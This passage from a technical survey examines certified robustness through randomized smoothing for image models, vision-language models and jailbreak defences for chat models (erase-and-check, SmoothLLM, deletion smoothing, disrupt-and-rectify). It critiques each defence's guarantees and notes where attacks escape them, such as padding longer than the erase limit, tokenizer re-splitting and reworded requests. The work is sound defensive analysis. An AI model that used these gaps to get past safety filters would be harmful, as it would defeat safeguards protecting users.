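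Belousov and colleagues attacked the system with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 3/255 but computed no certified radii. With low-noise denoising, classification accuracy was 46.3% under one standard attack and 2.2% under another. High-noise denoising withstood every attack they tried, but those attacks used at most one random noise sample per step. Lee and Kim's stronger attack on DiffPure used more than one, so the high-noise result may be too optimistic.

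Segmentation can be certified because each pixel can have its own vote. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, tested this on photographs of faces, with ordinary Gaussian noise and no denoiser. They certified a pixel if one label had more than 75% of its votes, which gives a radius of 0.67σ. They certified the correct label for 90.5% of pixels at σ = 0.1, but only 26.9% at σ = 0.5.

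### Bounding the features

A task that doesn't end in a vote may still rely on features, so another option is to certify that an attack can't change the features much. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for encoders such as CLIP, which represent images and texts as vectors that can be compared directly. The paper measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

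The smoothed encoder returns the average of the features of many noisy copies. Its guarantee depends on a score S between 0 and 1:

S = (1 + average cosine between the features of a noisy copy and those of the clean image) / 2.

For any perturbation of ℓ2 size r, the cosine between the smoothed features of the attacked image and the original features of the clean one is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1,

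as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(S). The proof uses the Lipschitz property of Salman, Yang and colleagues. It holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so the rescaled cosine can take the place of a vote share.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the average cosine under noise is 0.8, which makes S 0.9. After a perturbation of size 0.25, the similarity is at least 0.57. It is guaranteed to stay at 0.5 or more up to a radius of

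σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)) = 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.67) ≈ 0.30.

Xia and colleagues estimated S from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and computed the radius from that estimate. A strict certificate would need a lower confidence bound on S, as in ordinary smoothing. In this example, a simple bound from Hoeffding's inequality with α = 0.001 is about 0.88, which reduces the radius to 0.25.

Ordinary encoders are too sensitive to noise for the bound to be useful. Xia and colleagues left the encoder unchanged but trained two small networks, a denoiser in front of it and one that corrects its features. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, these networks raised the share of CLIP images whose similarity is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 from 2.6% to 94.3%. For SigLIP 2, a newer encoder, the share rose from 5.6% to 98.1%. Training and testing used the same 50 ImageNet classes, so the networks may do less well on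 other kinds of images.

A feature guarantee is more general than a label certificate, because any task that uses the features can build on it. But it doesn't guarantee that a particular label will stay the same, because when two labels match the image almost equally well, a tiny change in the features can alter which one the model picks.

To get a label certificate, one has to know how close the features are to a decision boundary. Suppose a system picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's features. Let a and b be the similarities of the winner and a rival, and ρ the similarity between those two labels. The closest the features can come to a tie between them is a vector whose cosine with the original features is

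γ = √(1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

If the guaranteed similarity stays above γ for every rival, the label can't change. With a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, γ is 0.95. The image in the example above has a guaranteed similarity of only 0.8 even before any attack, so its label isn't certified.

The results depend heavily on how far apart the labels are. In the 50-class ImageNet test, the CLIP system certified 72.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, about the same as ordinary smoothing with the same additions (73.3%). SigLIP 2 picked the right caption from many similar ones for 67.7% of clean images, but the method certified only 20.6% at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25.

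Surprisingly, the average label radius in the 50-class test was larger than the average feature radius (0.82 against 0.455 for CLIP). Xia and colleagues explain that features can move a long way without crossing a decision boundary. That can't be the full explanation, because γ is at least 0.70 for 50 evenly spaced labels, which is stricter than the 0.5 used for the feature radius. The classification test also added a trained layer after the encoder, and that layer's output is probably much more stable under noise than the features.

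Xia and colleagues also put the smoothed encoder into LLaVA-1.5, a predecessor of the LLaVA 1.6 model mentioned earlier. Under one strong attack, the share of correct captions rose from 1% to 63%, and the attacker's success rate fell from 93% to 3%. These results are empirical. The system averaged only eight noisy copies, and the attack allowed ℓ∞ changes of 16/255, which can add up to an ℓ2 norm of about 24 even in a 224 × 224 image, far more than the certificates cover.

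### Noise shaped by similar images

An ℓ2 ball contains every small change to an image, most of which never occur in real photographs. A user may care more about natural variation, such as differences in lighting or facial expression. Randomized Manifold Smoothing, the main proposal of Niazi and colleagues, adds noise only in directions in which similar images differ. It requires a collection of comparable images but no generative model.

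1. Find the 500 training images closest to the input in ℓ2 distance.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions in which these images vary and their standard deviation s in each.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σs in each direction and none in any other.
4. Count the votes and compute R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) as usual.

Dividing the component in each direction by that direction's s turns the noise into ordinary Gaussian noise, so the usual theorem applies. Reversing the division turns the certified ball into an ellipsoid that extends R·s in each direction. If R is 0.5, the certificate covers changes of up to 2 in a direction where s is 4, and up to 0.05 where s is 0.1.

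In a smile-detection test on 100 photographs of faces, the method certified 92% of images at some radius with σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing, whose classifier had collapsed to answering "no smile". But the same σ means very different amounts of noise in the two methods, as Niazi and colleagues acknowledge. In one example from a related test on image features, noise with σ = 1.0 moved the features by 90.3 in ordinary smoothing and by only 5.2 in the new method. In further tests with equal amounts of noise, they found that limiting the noise to these directions was an important part of the gain.

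The certificate gives almost no protection against an attacker. It covers at most 500 directions, while even a small colour image has thousands, and it does not cover a change with any component outside those directions. Niazi and colleagues say they aim at natural variation, not attacks.

Even for natural variation, the guarantee covers only predictions made with the noise shape computed for the original image. A deployed system that receives a changed image would look up that image's own neighbours and use a different noise shape. Súkeník and colleagues found the same problem with noise levels chosen for each image.

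The method also assumes that images close in pixel values differ in ways that matter to people. This is plausible for aligned portraits but not for ordinary photographs, where moving an object slightly to one side changes many pixels. Some of the directions may also change the right answer. The noise in the face test altered smiles and opened or closed mouths, yet the certificate requires the smile detector to give the same answer throughout the ellipsoid. If a smile disappears within that region, the certified label is wrong for those images. The excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues describe may therefore arise sooner here than with ℓ2 balls.

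### Voting on answers in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and replies in words. Two noisy copies of an image may produce "a brown dog" and "the dog is brown", and if every different wording counts as its own class, no answer is likely to win a majority. Seferis and colleagues solve this with an oracle, a second language model that sorts the answers into classes. They propose three versions:

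- The oracle judges each answer harmful or harmless.
- The model controls a robot with a fixed list of commands, and the oracle corrects typing errors in them.
- The oracle compares each new answer with the earlier ones. If it means the same as one of them, that answer gets another vote. Otherwise, it starts a new class.

In the first version, the model and the oracle together form an ordinary two-class classifier, so the smoothing theorem applies without any assumption about the oracle's accuracy. The theorem guarantees that the oracle's majority label won't change, but whether that label is correct depends on the oracle.

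Seferis and colleagues account for its errors as follows. Let p be the true share of harmless answers and e the oracle's error rate. The share that the oracle judges harmless is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and therefore p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

If the lower bound on q is 0.90 and e is 5%, the lower bound on p is 0.944. At σ = 0.5, correcting for errors increases the radius from 0.64 to 0.80, because random errors pull any majority towards one half. If e is unknown but below 50%, q itself is a valid lower bound on p, so the uncorrected radius is safe.

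Using an upper limit for e in this formula is not safe, because it can overstate the radius. If the oracle's true error rate is 1% but the defender enters 5%, the formula gives a radius of 0.80 instead of the correct 0.66.

The formula also assumes that both kinds of error are equally common. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of these correctly but also labels one in five harmful answers as harmless. It then labels 45% + 55% × 0.2 = 56% of the answers as harmless. With enough samples, the system certifies "harmless" although most of the answers are harmful.

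Comparing answers with each other creates another problem. The oracle may judge A equivalent to B and B to C, but not A to C, so the classes depend on the order in which the answers arrive. The votes then affect one another, but the theorem requires them to be independent. Choosing a reference answer from a small first sample and counting how many new answers match it would keep the votes independent.

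Seferis and colleagues tested only the first version. They gave LLaVA 1.6 harmful requests with an image, added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, and used the language model Gemma 2 as the oracle. The average certified radius was similar to those of image classifiers. For one of the four requests they show in detail, the model's answers were mostly harmful, so "harmless" had no certified radius. Using 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000 lowered certified accuracy by about 15%, in addition to the loss of radius described earlier.

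This is a fairly easy case for smoothing, because the model can refuse a request for help with a robbery even when the image is unclear. Noise at this level would do much more damage to answers about what the image shows.

A certified verdict doesn't make each answer safe either. If 60% of the answers are harmless, the majority verdict is "harmless", but a user who receives one answer at random gets a harmful one 40% of the time. The system could withhold the chosen answer unless the oracle also classifies it as harmless, but the certificate would not cover this extra check. The guarantee also holds only for the exact prompt used in certification, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can reword the request.

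## Can language models be certified in the same way?

Gaussian smoothing relies on colour values that can change slightly. A language model instead reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Certificates for text therefore measure changes by the number of edits, and the methods that produce them remove tokens instead of adding noise.

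### Distance between texts

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, counted in tokens or characters depending on the method. Hamming distance counts only substitutions, so it applies only to texts of equal length. A certified radius of r means that every text within r edits of the input gets the same label.

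"The film was good" and "the film was not good" are one edit apart. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 at the first sentence must give both the same label, so it will get one of them wrong. Excessive invariance is mostly a future problem for image certificates, but for text it can begin at the smallest possible radius. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

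Chat models raise a further difficulty because they face jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. The attacker starts from a harmful request and has no reason to keep the changes small or hidden. Some attacks append a string of characters, found by automated search, that can be longer than the request. Others reword the whole request, and a small edit radius doesn't cover changes that large.

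### Checking shortened versions of a prompt

Attacks that only add text leave the harmful request intact in the prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in a method called erase-and-check. The method needs a safety filter (a model that labels text harmful or safe) and a maximum number d of tokens to erase. It works as follows when the attack adds text to the end of a prompt.

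1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. If the filter flags any version, reject the prompt. Otherwise accept it.

Suppose the filter flags a certain ten-token request, and an attacker appends six tokens to it. If d is at least 6, one of the shortened versions is the original request, which the filter flags. The attack therefore fails whatever the six tokens are, even if all the other versions look safe, because one flagged version is enough.

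The share of plain harmful requests that the filter flags is therefore a lower limit on the share that erase-and-check flags after any attack of this kind. Nobody has to generate attacks to measure it. Kumar and colleagues tried two pretrained models as filters. Llama 2, a general language model that they simply prompted to judge each text, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. (A filter with a true rate of 98% would also get a perfect score on 120 requests about 9% of the time.)

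This guarantee is a theorem about the procedure, so it doesn't depend on how known attacks behave. With a deterministic filter, it also has no failure probability. But it applies only if the filter already recognises the original request, the attack leaves that request unchanged, and the padding is at most d tokens long. The guarantee also assumes that adding padding doesn't change the request's tokens, which may not hold because users send text. If the padding directly continues the last word of the request, the tokenizer may divide the joined text differently, so that no shortened version exactly matches the original.

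### More places to hide, more checks

The method has to try removing every block of up to d tokens if the attacker may insert one block anywhere, and every subset of up to d tokens if the attacker may scatter them. The table gives the number of filter runs for a 35-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Growth for a prompt of n tokens | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|
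| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about n × d | 511 |
| Scattered anywhere | up to about n^d | about 29 billion |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests on short prompts, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt for one block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

Each additional check can also raise a false alarm. If each check on a safe prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of raising one, 21 checks would reject 2% of safe prompts and 511 checks would reject 40%. Real errors are less independent. When checking for up to 20 tokens of padding at the end, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. When checking for a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere, DistilBERT still accepted 98.3%, probably because its training data included shortened safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster. The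 safe prompts were plain questions written by ChatGPT, such as one about supply and demand, so real users' prompts may cause more false alarms.

A large d can also make erase-and-check reject harmless prompts, because added words can make a harmful request harmless. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a dangerous question followed by "Do not answer this". Erase-and-check would reject that prompt once d is large enough to remove the last sentence.

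Kumar and colleagues also compared their rule with a majority vote over the same shortened versions. With d = 20, a majority vote can't certify more than ten added tokens, because beyond that the versions that still contain added tokens could form a majority. The limit is often lower, since a request that has lost several of its own tokens may no longer look harmful. Their rule avoids both problems by requiring only one version to be flagged, but its guarantee covers only harmful prompts. An attacker could still add text to a safe prompt to get it rejected, though few would have a reason to.

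Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions detected more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds. But the certificate no longer holds, because the sample may leave out the one version that matches the original request.

### Voting on random subsets of tokens

Smoothing by token deletion is closer to the image method. It classifies many copies of a text, each with most of its tokens missing, and counts the votes. An edit can affect a copy's vote only if that copy contains the edited token.

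Suppose a text has n tokens, each copy keeps m of them at random, and an attacker substitutes r tokens. The chance that a copy contains none of the substituted tokens is

ρ = C(n − r, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Such a copy is identical whether it comes from the original or the altered text, so the classifier gives it the same label. The attacker can change at most the remaining share of the votes, 1 − ρ. In the worst case, the winner loses that share and the runner-up gains it, so the label is certain to stay the same if

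p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each copy keeps ten of them, and the winning class gets at least 90% of the votes. With two classes, the margin is at least 0.8, so 1 − ρ, the probability that a copy keeps at least one substituted token, must be below 0.4. This probability is 0.348 for four substitutions and 0.416 for five, so the certificate covers up to four.

This is a theorem about the smoothed classifier, and it holds for any base classifier and any attack within the radius. However, a certificate is possible only if the copies keep less than half of the text. If they keep 70% of the tokens, a single substituted token appears in 70% of the copies, and a base classifier that reacts to that token could reverse even a unanimous vote.

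*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to chat models under the name Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method hides a random share of the user's tokens from the model but always keeps the system's instructions. The votes decide whether to refuse. Language models handle missing tokens badly, so the team fine-tuned Llama 3 on prompts with gaps rather than using an off-the-shelf model.

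Their proof gives the condition above, but their theorem and algorithm use a weaker, incorrect one, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ. The table compares the median radii they report with the largest radii the correct condition allows, even for a unanimous vote. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
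|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70%, where the method certifies nothing. With their 100,000 samples, even their incorrect condition would allow at most seven edits at that setting, so the reported median of 8 and average of 14.6 remain unexplained. The defence may still work in practice, though without a guarantee. At the same setting, it reduced the measured success rate of one strong attack from 84.2% to 1.2%.

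### Certifying insertions and deletions

The proof also applies only when the original and altered texts have the same length, but many jailbreaks add tokens. Hidden tokens in Certified Semantic Smoothing keep their places in the sequence, so an insertion shifts everything after it. Deleting tokens instead of hiding them solves this, because whenever random deletion removes every inserted token, the remaining text could also have come from the original.

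*RS-Del* (2023) introduced edit-distance certificates based on this overlap. The usual approach, which relies on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, looked "insurmountable" because the set of texts within a given edit distance is hard to work with. If the method deletes each token independently with probability 0.9 and the winning class has 90% of the votes, the overlap argument certifies the prediction against up to 15 deletions, five insertions or four substitutions by an attacker. If the attacker can mix all three, it certifies up to four edits in total.

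Huang and colleagues increase the deletion rate with the length of the text, because longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. An attacker who changes the length therefore also changes the rate, just as altering an image can change a noise level chosen for each image. Their certificate accounts for this by computing the worst case for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

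They tested the method on reviews of local businesses and films, on spam, and on unreliable news, using a pretrained language model fine-tuned on texts with deletions. Compared with a fixed deletion rate, the average certified radius grew by more than 50% on average, and clean accuracy fell by at most two points. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. About five extra edits could account for an increase of that size, because each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

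These results don't carry over easily to harmful requests, which averaged 16 tokens in Kumar and colleagues' test set. A copy that keeps a tenth of such a request has one or two tokens left, too few to tell what the user wants.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that attack padding found by automated search tends to stop working when a few of its characters change. It makes several copies of a prompt, usually no more than 20, and randomly replaces a small percentage of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as harmful or not. The system returns one of the answers that received the majority label.

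Their formula for its success assumes that the padding is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack works if fewer than k of its characters change and always fails otherwise. Let s be the chance that a random copy has at least k changed characters in the padding. With N copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · s^t · (1 − s)^(N−t), summed over all t from N/2 to N.

The calculation is correct, but the result depends on an assumption about how the attack behaves. Unlike an image certificate, the formula doesn't cover padding that an attacker has designed to survive the changes. Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. They built an attack aimed at an approximation of SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than ordinary attacks, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a stronger one.

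In the original paper's experiments, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of a padding attack from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of an attack that rewords requests in natural language. It also made the models less useful. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

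### A gradual decline instead of a threshold

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption by changing more and more characters in the padding and measuring how often the attack still worked. Success declined gradually and never quite reached zero. For scattered changes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

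This gives 4.4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. Replacing a block of neighbouring characters instead gives a fitted curve that levels off at 4.3%.

They replace the threshold with a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the padding have changed. (This ε is unrelated to the noise in image smoothing.) The chance s that one copy stops the attack is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance that at least k characters of its padding have changed.

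In their worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them padding, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random. With k = 6, about 97.8% of copies have at least six changes in the padding. With ε = 0.05, the chance s that a single copy is safe is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of success. By their formula, ten copies would fail only about once in 50,000 attempts, and two copies would succeed 99.5% of the time because a tie counts as safe.

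Those figures are too optimistic, because the 5% is an average over many attacks, while the formula only works if the rate is 5% for each attack. Suppose one attack in 20 survives almost any change and the others never do. The average is still 5%, but voting over more copies doesn't stop the attack that survives, so the defence fails about 5% of the time however many copies it uses.

The original assumption is optimistic because it treats attacks that sometimes survive as always failing, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it "overly conservative". Their version is more realistic, but it still assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, and they measured the curves only on two models with seven billion parameters. A different attack or model needs new measurements.

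### Repairing the altered copies

SmoothLLM feeds the model garbled text, just as plain smoothing feeds an image classifier noisy pictures. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the solution used in denoised smoothing. The method alters characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy using a step such as spelling correction, paraphrasing, summarising or translation. The model answers the repaired copies, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse. If the vote favours answering, the user gets the answer to the original prompt.

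The "guarantee" in the title is again conditional. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability s, the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − β as long as

s ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

For ten copies and β = 0.05, the paper's bound requires s to be at least 0.89. The paper calls this bound tight, but an exact calculation requires only about 0.70. The paper's fast setting uses two copies, for which the bound requires a probability above 1, so it guarantees nothing at β = 0.05.

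The theorem doesn't show that s is high for a new attack. The paper argues from a Lipschitz constant that altering more of the prompt will raise s far enough. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a quantity can change, so it can't ensure that s rises.

The measured results are better than SmoothLLM's. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded against Vicuna and how often the model followed harmless instructions correctly. The method in the last row uses a small network trained to choose the repair operation, while the method in the row above picks one at random.

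| Defence | Added padding | Reworded requests | Combined strategies | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt and rectify, random | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 30.5% |
| Disrupt and rectify, trained | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

In this test, erase-and-check halved the model's success on harmless instructions, a far greater loss than the 2% to 3% false-alarm rate in Kumar and colleagues' own tests. The instructions in this test may be harder for a filter to judge than the plain questions Kumar and colleagues used. On another model, Qwen2.5, padding attacks got past erase-and-check 10.3% of the time. Under the certificate, this can happen only if the filter missed the harmful request even without padding, or if the attack fell outside the assumed form, for instance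 because the padding was too long.

Lin, Niu and colleagues aimed the rewording attack directly at each defence of Vicuna. It succeeded 12% of the time against erase-and-check, 22% against the trained version of their own method and 60% against SmoothLLM. None of the guarantees covers this attack. The erase-and-check guarantee holds only if the original request survives word for word. For the other two methods, which use voting, one would first have to show that most altered copies of a reworded request lead to a refusal.
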